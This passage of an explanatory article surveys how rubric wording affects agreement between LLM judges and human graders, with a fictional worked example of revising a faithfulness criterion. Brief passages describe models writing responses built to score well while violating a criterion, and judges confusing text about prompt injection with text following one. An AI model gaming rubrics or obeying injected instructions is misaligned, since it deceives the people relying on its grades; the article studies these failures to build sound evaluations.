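| SummEval | With experts (Kendall's tau) | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench | Among judges | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| HealthBench | With physicians (macro F1) | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| USR | Among judges | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
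| USR | With annotators (Spearman) | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges (alpha) by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092), while rewriting other clauses barely changed it. Disagreement among judges was therefore a good guide to which clauses they read differently. But the judges' agreement with the experts (tau) changed by only −0.007, and the interval of −0.037 to 0.021 rules out a large gain but not a small one.

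The other two datasets gave null results. On HealthBench, the procedure rewrote only five of the 34 criteria. Those five covered 15% of the graded items, and none had suitable examples. Macro F1 fell, but not significantly after Han and Kim corrected for nine comparisons. On USR, alpha rose by 0.027, less than the 0.05 they had set in advance as the smallest rise worth counting.

Rewriting the undisputed clauses gave slightly better agreement with people on all three datasets, though each difference could be due to chance. A plain rewrite of the whole rubric, without information about disagreements, changed agreement by less than 0.01. Sharma and colleagues saw much more damage when a model expanded experts' criteria. The difference may be because Han and Kim told their editor not to add new requirements.

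Rewriting the disputed clauses may have helped a little on SummEval, even though tau stayed below its value for the original rubric. Both edited versions started from the rubric in list form, and converting it to a list had already lowered tau from 0.501 to 0.480. Rewriting the disputed clauses then raised it to 0.494. The drop could be due to chance, and the paper doesn't test the increase for significance.

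The choice of models also limits what the study can show. Three of the five judges and the editor are Claude models, so the new wording may suit how Claude models read. The other two judges are small models from two other companies. The editor also had only one attempt at rewording each clause.

### How judges can agree more without getting closer to people

Suppose a rubric for summaries has the clause "includes only important information". Five judges grade a summary that quotes a bystander. Three rate the quote unimportant and fail the summary, and the other two pass it. After the rubric's editor sees the split and adds "Quotes from bystanders are not important", all five fail the summary.

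| | Pairs of judges that agree | Judges that match the experts, if the experts would fail it | Judges that match the experts, if they would pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| After | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The new sentence removes the ambiguity in either case. Whether it helps depends on what the experts think of bystanders' quotes, which the editor had no evidence about. If the editor guesses right on half of the disputed clauses, the gains and losses cancel out. Han and Kim explain their SummEval result this way, although they didn't check how the experts read each clause.

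Extra agreement among judges can even make a panel worse. Suppose k judges each have a correlation of r with people and of ρ with one another. The correlation between their average score and people's is then:

R = r / √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

If ρ rises while r stays the same, the judges share more of their errors, so averaging cancels fewer of them and R falls.

If each judge on SummEval had stayed as close to the experts as before, the rise in alpha from 0.577 to 0.646 would have lowered the panel's tau with the experts from 0.501 to about 0.48. It fell only to 0.494, so the individual judges may have moved slightly closer to the experts, by about 0.01. This is a rough estimate because alpha and tau aren't ordinary correlations, but it suggests that a developer who uses a single judge wouldn't have gained much either.

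### A correct explanation with the wrong verdict

Clear wording can also fail because a judge gives an answer that doesn't match its reasoning. Under one HealthBench criterion, a response passes only if it does not ask the user for more information, but the instructions use a double negation. The judge must check whether the response seeks more context, apply the rule "If yes, fail", and return "true" only if nothing failed.

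Before the main experiment, Han and Kim tried this criterion on a made-up conversation. The user says that a clinic's directory lists Desk Azure as the place to collect a document, then asks where to go to collect it. The bad response asks which desk the directory lists. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response asks a follow-up question and should therefore fail. It then returned "true", adding that the criterion "is met (meaning it fails the rubric requirement)". GPT-6 Luna also passed the response but gave no explanation, so its reason is unknown.

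The criterion is easy to get backwards, but it is hard to call it ambiguous, because it states exactly when to return "true" and when to return "false". Han and Kim nonetheless call the problem an ambiguity of the sort their procedure should find. The procedure didn't select the criterion for rewriting. It looks for disagreement between judges, so it can't detect a mistake they all make.

The criterion "The response answers without asking the user for anything" would set the same standard with one fewer negation. More reasoning may also help. Luna had been running with reasoning off, and it passed the preliminary checks after Han and Kim raised the setting by one step.

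### Standards that judges share with one another

Judges that agree may have a common standard that people don't hold. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, looked for this in 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people had graded each answer on three criteria:

- **Task quality:** whether the answer meets the constraints of the task, which a grader can check.
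- **Linguistic acceptability:** whether it would sound grammatical and natural to a native speaker.
- **Hallucinations:** whether it contains unsupported content.

Five judges (GPT-4, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) graded the same answers. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between two graders.

| Criterion | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people | Judge–person figure as a share of the figure for two people |
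|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

On the last two criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but they agreed with people much less.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of criterion, calling task quality objective and the other two subjective. With only one objective criterion in the study, other explanations remain possible. Whether a claim has support is usually a question of fact, so "hallucinations" is an odd example of a subjective criterion. On linguistic acceptability, the judges may be worse at Odia or Marathi than native speakers are. The gap also varied by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu. The study didn't test longer definitions, so it doesn't show how much improving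 the wording could have helped.

Adding judges brings diminishing returns, as the formula for R predicts. Mukherjee and colleagues report their results as angles. The figures below are the cosines of those angles, which are correlations with the average grade of two people. The last column shows the third person's correlation with that average.

| Criterion | One judge | Five judges, averaged | Projected limit with more judges | One person |
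|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The paper emphasizes its projection that no number of these judges would reach a single person's level on the two subjective criteria, but the remaining shortfall is only 0.01 to 0.03. Comparing many judges with one person also favors the judges, since an average of five people would do better than one person too.

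Examples graded by people supplied some of what the criteria had left out. On a separate set of medical answers, grades from the small model Sarvam-M had a correlation of 0.106 with human grades when the model was given only the criteria. Adding up to three graded examples per criterion and language raised the correlation to 0.184, while fine-tuning on thousands of human grades raised it only to about 0.12 or 0.13. Even 0.184 is very low, and the examples made almost no difference for Aya Expanse, another of the three models tested.

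### Dropping a criterion instead of rewriting it

An author who can't tell which reading people hold could also delete the disputed criterion. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, give each criterion a score that depends only on how often the judges are unanimous:

score = (1 + texts on which all judges agree) / (2 + texts graded)

A criterion stays if its score is at least 0.80. If three judges apply a criterion to 20 texts and are unanimous on 17, its score is 18/22 = 0.82 and it stays. If they are unanimous on only 15, its score is 16/22 = 0.73 and it is removed.

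On the legal tasks from JudgmentBench, this raised kappa between the judges' majority verdict and human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. Like Han and Kim, Chen and colleagues chose the criteria using disagreement among judges and no human grades, but agreement with people rose on these tasks and not on SummEval.

Someone can delete a criterion without knowing what it should have meant. If judges grade 100 texts on each of ten criteria, and match people on 95% of verdicts for six criteria and 60% for the other four, overall agreement is 81%. Deleting those four raises agreement to 95%, although no judge has changed a verdict. The new figure describes an easier set of criteria, so it isn't evidence that the judges have become better at grading the original set.

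Rewriting keeps all ten criteria and tries to change the judge's verdicts. If the editor picks the right readings, the judge can grade everything the rubric was meant to cover, but wrong readings cause harm that deleting the four criteria would have avoided.

Deleting disputed criteria reduces what the rubric covers. Chen and colleagues' filter kept 286 of 624 criteria on one set of finance tasks and 81 of 195 on another. The paper gives no such count for the legal tasks. The disputed criteria may well be the ones their author cares about. The help-desk manager might start with "gives the refund date", "uses the customer's name" and "sounds as if somebody cares". The filter would probably remove the third, and the judge would then pass a cold reply that included the date and the name.

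Unanimity also predicts agreement with another model much better than it predicts agreement with people. On the finance tasks, where an LLM supplied the reference labels, the score's correlation with agreement was 0.56 to 0.59. On the legal tasks, where people supplied the labels, it was 0.127. The judges there passed 55.6% to 62.9% of items, while people passed 47.1%. A filter based on disagreement can't correct leniency that all the judges share. It also needs at least three judges, and it brought no extra gain on HealthBench, where Chen and colleagues used two.

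### When the physicians disagree

Clearer wording might also reduce disagreement among people. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of HealthBench cases, where each case is one answer paired with one criterion. If vague criteria caused most of these disagreements, some criteria would produce far more of them than others.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas found that disagreement between physicians depended only slightly on which criterion they were applying. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in whether an answer passed, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. They disagreed slightly more on criteria that called for a value judgement, and the length of a criterion made no significant difference. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in grades, so the disagreement was not caused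 by a few harsh graders.

What the user had left out mattered more. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

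Surprisingly, genuine medical ambiguity made no difference. Perhaps physicians easily agree that an answer should admit uncertainty when medicine has no settled view. But when a user asks for a dose without giving an age, one physician may accept the adult dose while another thinks the chatbot should have asked for it.

Borgohain and Mariathas point out that these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and conclude that better rubrics alone won't raise the ceiling on agreement. That may be too pessimistic. It is hard to predict whether two particular physicians will disagree about a particular answer, so even an important cause will explain little of the variation. If the cases with missing information had the same disagreement rate as the others, the overall rate in this table would fall from 19% to 13%, or by nearly a third. This assumes that the missing information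 causes the disagreement, which the study doesn't prove.

An author could get some of that reduction without changing the conversations by writing a criterion such as "If the user hasn't given an age, the answer asks for it before giving a dose." Physicians who had assumed different things about the patient could then apply the same rule. But the study can't show how much a rule like this would help, because all 34 of its criteria are general ones from a single benchmark.

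The data also can't show how much of the disagreement any wording could remove. About 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, and no physician graded the same case twice, so some of the splits may be between physicians who would have graded the case differently on another day.

### Experts, lay users and the word "clear"

People with the same information can still disagree because they want different things. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of chatbot answers to 25 questions in their field. Lay users compared the same pairs. GPT-4 also compared them, once with an ordinary prompt and once with instructions to act as an expert. The table shows how often they preferred the same answer overall.

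| Who agreed | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay users | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, with lay users | 76% | 76% |

The expert instructions made GPT-4 agree more with the experts and less with the lay users. The shift is tiny, since four percentage points seem to correspond to one question out of 25. Still, an instruction could plausibly bring a judge closer to one group and further from another.

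The explanations suggest that GPT-4 tended to equate clarity with detail, while the experts wanted simple language and no more information than a client could take in. One psychologist praised an answer as "short, sweet, and to the point" because a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder might worry about anything extra. When GPT-4 acted as an expert, its agreement with psychologists about clarity fell from 70% to 40%. That drop amounts to only about three questions, but imitating how experts talk could plausibly lead a model to favour technical answers that real experts find unclear.

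Defining "clear" as "brief and free of jargon" would probably make GPT-4 agree more with the psychologists, but it might make GPT-4 agree less with lay users if they like the detail. Szymanski and colleagues asked lay users only for their overall preference, so we don't know how those users judge clarity.

### Checkable and debatable criteria in research plans

Scientific research plans are a useful test because graders can check some of their qualities against the text but have to argue about others. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), a benchmark that asks models to turn a research idea into a plan, two annotators answered yes/no questions about 30 plans. They gave the same answer 88.4% of the time (κ = 0.768), and GPT-5 matched the final human labels with an F1 of 0.937.

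Agreement was much lower when graders had to compare whole plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), machine-learning experts compared plans that a model wrote before and after training, with three experts for each of 100 research goals. A jury of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 used the same guidelines, but its majority verdict had a kappa of only 0.297 with the experts' consensus.

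The judges agreed with the experts 78% to 84% of the time on which plan better addressed the stated requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time on which was clearer to execute. The amount of wording doesn't explain the gap, because the two criteria have descriptions of similar length. The clarity criterion is which plan makes it clearer "what needs to be done, how, and why", and its description includes a warning against vague plans. A grader can compare a plan with a list of requirements, but whether its steps are clear depends on who has to carry them out.

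Part of the gap is probably an artefact of how often the experts preferred the trained model's plan, though. They preferred it 77.1% of the time on requirements and 43.7% of the time on clarity. A judge that always chose the trained model's plan would therefore have agreed with them about 77% of the time on requirements, and the judges' 78% to 84% isn't much better.

In more recent work, some LLM judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, even on debatable qualities. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities, and the average correlation between experts was 0.57. GPT-6 Astra's correlation with them was 0.59, while the smaller Qwen3.8-27B's was 0.43, so a better model helped a good deal. Soundness was the hardest quality to agree on for both people and LLM judges.

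It is easier for a judge to match the average of two experts than to match one expert, because averaging removes some of their individual quirks. *IdeaScientist* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 between two experts, and of 0.51 to 0.59 between its three best judges and the experts' average. By the formula for R, the judges' correlation with a single expert would be only about 0.45 to 0.52, which is lower than the correlation between the two experts.

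Agreement between two people isn't a strict ceiling for a judge, either. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time when comparing research reports, while two experts agreed only 58% of the time. Suppose four of five experts prefer report A. Only six of the ten possible pairs of experts agree, or 60%, but a judge that also prefers A agrees with four of the five, or 80%. A judge can beat the human figure just by siding with the majority. (The study used only ten pairs of reports, so the 68% could easily have been 54% or 80%.)

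An LLM judge given the same rubric as people may still use the scale differently. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), three models rated research ideas with the same rubric and scale that scientists had used. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, but the models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Two of the models also rated AI-written ideas as more novel than the scientists' own, which the scientists' ratings didn't support.

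### Settling a dispute or picking a side

In Goel and colleagues' study, the experts usually counted a requirement as met if the plan addressed it even imperfectly, while the judges were stricter about partial fulfilment. The two groups seem to have disagreed only about how complete a plan had to be to earn a "yes", not about what makes a good plan. Adding a sentence to the criteria such as "Count the requirement as met if the plan names a method for it, even without details" would probably resolve the disagreement.

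A definition of "clear" could make graders agree without settling which answers are clear. Suppose two dietitians grade 50 answers for clarity and give the same verdict on 30. Their employer then defines a clear answer as one with no more than 150 words, and they agree on all 50. They now agree about length, which doesn't show that a vague criterion has become precise.

The employer could test what the rule did by showing the dietitians new answers without the rule and asking which ones they would give to a client. If they now agree on 45 of 50, the rule probably drew their attention to something they both value. If they still agree on only 30, they were just counting words when they applied the rule, and one of them may think many of the answers they both passed are bad.

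A criterion can rightly pick a side if it belongs to one person, such as the help-desk manager, because it should express only her view. But a model editing her criterion may pick the other side without her noticing, because the new wording is clear and the judges all agree. In a benchmark that claims to represent physicians in general, a precise rule makes the scores reproducible. If half of physicians would ask for the patient's age and half would give the adult dose, though, a chatbot can lose points under that rule for doing what half of them would do.

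## How can a criterion be written and tested before its grades are trusted?

Only people can say which reading of a criterion is right, so its author has to check the judge's grades against grades that people gave by hand. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Write down what the criterion is for and what it doesn't cover.
2. Collect varied texts, including difficult ones.
3. Have people grade them without seeing the judge's grades, and lock part of the set away as a held-out set.
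4. Run the judge on the rest.
5. Sort the disagreements by cause.
6. Change the wording where the wording is the cause, and run the judge again.
7. After the last revision, run the judge once on the held-out set.

Suppose an editor wants an LLM judge to pass or fail summaries of council reports for a local newsletter. Her criterion is "The summary is faithful to the source." This example and all its figures are fictional.

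### Deciding what "faithful" has to cover

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for anyone setting up an LLM judge. They are grouped into five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, a trial phase, the final set-up, and the evaluation of the results. The questions about criteria include what good output looks like, what the criteria miss, whose values they reflect, and whether anyone should be measuring the concept at all.

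The editor's answers affect her wording. Her readers may object to a planning application because of a summary, so a missing condition is a serious fault. A faithful summary can still skip the most important decision, so she needs a separate criterion for coverage. After users define the output they want, Chehbouni and colleagues encourage them to consider what it must not do, which is often easier to put into words. The editor decides that a summary must not present a proposal as settled or add facts from elsewhere.

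*LLJ Cards*, a documentation scheme based on earlier literature, asks users to record every model and wording they tried and their rule for stopping. This record is useful because a high score means less if it is the best of many attempts. The paper reports no gain in agreement with people from using the scheme.

### Choosing the texts and grading them

If a model writes mostly good summaries, a random sample will contain few bad ones, and the test will hardly show whether the judge can spot them. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had language models turn lists of facts into sentences in four languages, and wanted a judge to score each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the facts. They expected mostly 5s, so they first ran a judge with a draft prompt and used its scores to find weaker texts. Their final sample of 540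 still had only 66 from the lowest group.

Chehbouni and colleagues recommend combining a random sample with difficult cases. The editor collects 100 summaries at random and 100 difficult ones, then puts half of each group in the held-out set. She keeps summaries of the same report in the same set, because a judge prompt revised on one may do unusually well on another. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim likewise split their texts by article or conversation. They extracted the human grades for the evaluation texts only after fixing the rest of the design.

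Kochelka and colleagues graded their sample themselves, with the judge's scores and the names of the models hidden. They agreed on guidelines, discussed each unclear text, and added their decisions to the guidelines. They then reviewed all the scores using the finished guidelines, which was sensible because people's criteria drift as they grade. They had also written the criterion, so their grades are good evidence of what they meant by it. But each text has only one final grade, so we can't tell from the study how consistently they applied the criterion.

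### Two revisions

When a rubric has several criteria, its author needs to know which ones the judge gets wrong. Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch's software for grading criteria separately, can calculate kappa for each one and combine the verdicts into a weighted score. It also shuffles the order of the answer options, lets the judge answer that it can't assess the text, and requires a reason for every verdict.

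The paper's main experiments don't compare separate requests with a joint one, so they show no gain in human agreement from separation. They do show why the breakdown is useful. On 100 artificial chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the labels for reply length 81% of the time, but it recognised only 14% of the replies labelled too long. (A language model generated the labels as well as the conversations.)

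The editor is testing one criterion. With her first wording, the judge agrees with her on 70 of the 100 summaries she is using for revision. She reads the judge's reasons for its grades on the other 30 and sorts them. The table shows the counts and how they change with her two revisions.

| Cause of disagreement (fictional data) | First wording | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge fails a rounded figure that she accepts | 9 | 1 | 1 |
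| Judge passes a true fact from outside the source | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Judge passes a summary that drops a condition | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Judge fails a fair inference | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Judge overlooks a plain error | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Editor overlooked a plain error | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agreement** | **70%** | **80%** | **90%** |
| **Kappa** | **0.35** | **0.58** | **0.79** |

Her second wording is "Every claim in the summary appears in the source. Rounded figures are acceptable. Facts from elsewhere are not, even if they are true." This mostly fixes the two largest problems but creates another. One report records a vote of seven to two, and the judge fails a summary that mentions "a large majority" because those words don't appear in the report.

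Her third wording is: "The source supports every claim in the summary, directly or by an obvious inference. Rounded figures are acceptable. Facts from elsewhere are not, even if they are true. If a decision depends on a condition, the summary gives the condition." One of the dropped conditions was that a library would close unless a grant arrived. She doesn't mention the library in the criterion, because a rule about it would be useless for other reports.

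In two of the original disagreements, the judge had correctly flagged wrong dates that she had missed, so she corrected her grades. Those changes alone would have raised the first wording's agreement from 70% to 72%. She can safely accept the judge's correction on a date because she can check it against the report, but she keeps her own grade when they disagree about what "faithful" means.

The four errors the judge overlooked are wrong figures deep in long reports. The criterion already forbids them, so adding detail to it probably won't help, though a stronger model might.

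Random variation between runs can make a useless edit look good. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes about 50 revisions of a judge's prompt, made with the help of an AI agent, over which kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.55. But kappa could differ by about 0.13 between runs of the same prompt. The team therefore tested one change at a time, ignored small changes in kappa, and rejected edits that gave the right score for the wrong reason. The editor instead changed several things at once, so only her list of causes gives her some idea of which sentence had which effect.

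### Repairing a rubric with human preferences

An organisation with thousands of human comparisons can automate part of this work. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, a paper from Amazon, start with 1,000 pairs of responses and a record of which one in each pair was preferred. Their method has four steps:

1. A model lists 5 to 15 criteria on which the two responses in each pair differ.
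2. Software merges similar criteria and selects about 20.
3. An audit checks whether the criteria are well formed, whether judges apply them consistently, whether they predict preferences, and whether a bad response can exploit them.
4. A repair either replaces criteria that predict preferences poorly or rewrites those that are easy to exploit.

The first kind of repair keeps a criterion only if the preferred response usually scores higher on it. A brevity criterion, for example, may give different scores to the two responses in many pairs, but it would be dropped if the shorter response were preferred only half the time. On new pairs, selecting criteria this way raised the judges' accuracy at picking the preferred response from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over three judges, two prompt formats and four datasets.

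That overstates the gain in agreement with people. Accuracy rose by about 10.5 points on one dataset, UltraFeedback, whose preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people. It rose by only one or two points on each of the other three. Judges with no rubric did about as well as those with the repaired one (68.7% against 68.5%, excluding a combination of judge and prompt format that often produced no usable answer). The repair seems mainly to have removed criteria that were making the judges worse.

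In the second kind of repair, a model is given examples of a criterion's failures and chooses from seven types of edit. For example, it can limit the criterion to prompts where it applies, or replace "good reasoning" with steps that a judge can look for. If the editor used a scale, an edit such as "Cap at 2 if any verifiably false claim is present" would suit her criterion.

Another model then wrote responses designed to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. Rewriting the criteria reduced the share of these responses that succeeded from 46.4% to 36.0%, but the judges' accuracy on people's preferences hardly changed (65.0% before, 64.9% after). The 36.0% is approximate because a model decided which responses were exploits. In a check on 42 responses, people agreed with 73% of those it flagged.

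### Why some examples have to stay unseen

The editor's third wording reached 90% on summaries she had studied while writing it. Kochelka and colleagues show how misleading such a figure can be. They revised their prompt using the 540 texts, with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, then tested the final version on 108 new ones. The table gives quadratic-weighted kappas between judge and human scores for faithfulness.

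| Judge | Texts used for revision | Held-out texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Only DeepSeek's agreement dropped sharply, which suggests that the revisions had fitted the prompt to its behaviour on those particular texts. Its exact agreement fell less, from 54.8% to 48.1%, and that drop alone could be chance. The choice of judge also affected the study's conclusion. Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models are less faithful when given false facts, and the loss in faithfulness was 0.177 points when DeepSeek judged and 0.049 when Kimi did.

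Luck can produce a high score even if nobody looks at the examples. Suppose an author tries ten wordings on ten examples, and each wording has a true agreement of 70%. The chance that a given wording gets nine or ten right is:

10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.149

Treating the wordings as independent, the chance that at least one of them scores 90% or more is:

1 − (1 − 0.149)¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

Suppose an author tests ten wordings of a criterion on ten examples, and each wording would agree with people on an average of 70% of new examples. If the wordings' errors were independent, the chance that at least one wording reaches 90% agreement on the test would be about 80%. Similar wordings tend to fail on the same texts, so the actual chance is somewhere between 15% and 80%. With 50 examples and independent errors, the chance that any of the ten wordings reaches 90% is below 1%, but the chance that at least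 one reaches 80% is still about 56%. Small test sets are common in practice. The ten evaluation suites in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) have between 9 and 100 cases each.

On the editor's held-out set, the third wording agrees with her on 84 of 100 summaries (κ = 0.66). The first wording agrees with her on 72, so the real improvement is probably nearer 12 points than 20. The third wording corrects 17 of the first wording's verdicts and gets 5 wrong that the first got right, a split that would be unlikely if the two were equally good. It agrees with her on 46 of the 50 random summaries, which are the better guide to everyday use, and on 38 of the 50 difficult ones.

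If she rewrites the criterion again to fix the remaining 16 disagreements, those summaries become part of her revision set, and she needs new ones for the next test.

### How uncertain is a figure from 50 examples?

*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* includes a typical small check. That paper (2026) used a judge to sort a model's errors into three types, and one of its authors labelled 50 of the same errors without seeing the judge's labels. They agreed on 39, or 78%. If the 50 were a random sample, an approximate 95% interval for the true agreement p would be:

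p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.78 ± 0.11

The interval runs from about 67% to 89%. The kappa of 0.633 has an interval from roughly 0.44 to 0.82, which the usual labels would call anything from "moderate" to "almost perfect" agreement. Narrowing the first interval to five points either side would take about 260 examples. Fifty examples are enough to reject a terrible judge, but not to choose between two decent wordings whose results differ by five points.

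Even with a larger sample, a judge needs other checks. Norman and colleagues recommend testing it on at least two benchmarks with different kinds of labels, and measuring consistency and bias together. Two judges already in commercial use repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly, yet those verdicts depended noticeably on which answer appeared first.

### When to stop adding detail

After her third wording, the editor has ten disagreements left in the revision set. In four, the judge overlooked an error. The other six have several causes, each accounting for one or two cases. A rule for each cause would mostly describe those few summaries, so an editor might limit what she adds. For the same reason, Roy and colleagues limit a repaired criterion to 150 words and two clauses about what not to reward.

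**Graded examples** are worth trying when the author can recognise a good text but can't explain what makes it good. On RiceChem, a set of chemistry answers that Rao and Callison-Burch use to test Autorubric, five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with human graders from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong.

The effect of adding examples varies between judges. In *Who judges the judges?* (2026), five examples per criterion raised agreement by 5 to 12 points for three small models but not for a fourth, which gained 44 points on one criterion and lost 30 on another. The test had only 44 usable cases. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that average agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86 with 20 examples, but the test used only ten questions.

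**A trained judge** makes sense when there are hundreds or thousands of human grades for a standard that won't change. On RiceChem, a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, reached 86.8%, while Gemini reached 80.7% when given examples. RoBERTa had learned from about 1,000 graded answers to the same four exam questions, so a new exam would need new grades. But on the Indian-language medical answers that Mukherjee and colleagues studied, a few examples helped one small judge more than fine-tuning did.

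Other ways of using human grades require fewer resources. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) trains a short string of numbers to accompany the prompt and leaves the model itself unchanged. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) proposes a statistical model that learns from a limited number of human grades how to correct the judge's scores. This correction should work well for a judge that is consistently too strict. For example, the essay judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's other study matched raters far more often after every score was raised by one level. The correction can't do much about errors that follow no pattern.

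**Human graders** are the simplest choice for a small job. If the editor had only 200 summaries to check, she could grade them all in the time it takes to prepare her test set. Preparing one is much more worthwhile for a large job. Kochelka and colleagues graded 648 texts by hand so that they could use a judge on 102,492.

People may also have to grade the cases a judge keeps getting wrong. The small models in *Who judges the judges?* confused text that described a prompt injection (an instruction planted to hijack a model) with text that followed one, and changing the prompt alone didn't fix this.

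Comparing two judges' scores is one way to find texts that a person should check. Kimi and DeepSeek gave scores at opposite ends of the faithfulness scale to 3,337 of the 102,492 texts, about 3%. Nearly 80% of these were in Upper Sorbian, which none of the human graders spoke, so someone who knows the language would be especially useful. People should also check a sample of the texts the judges agree on, since both judges can make the same mistake.
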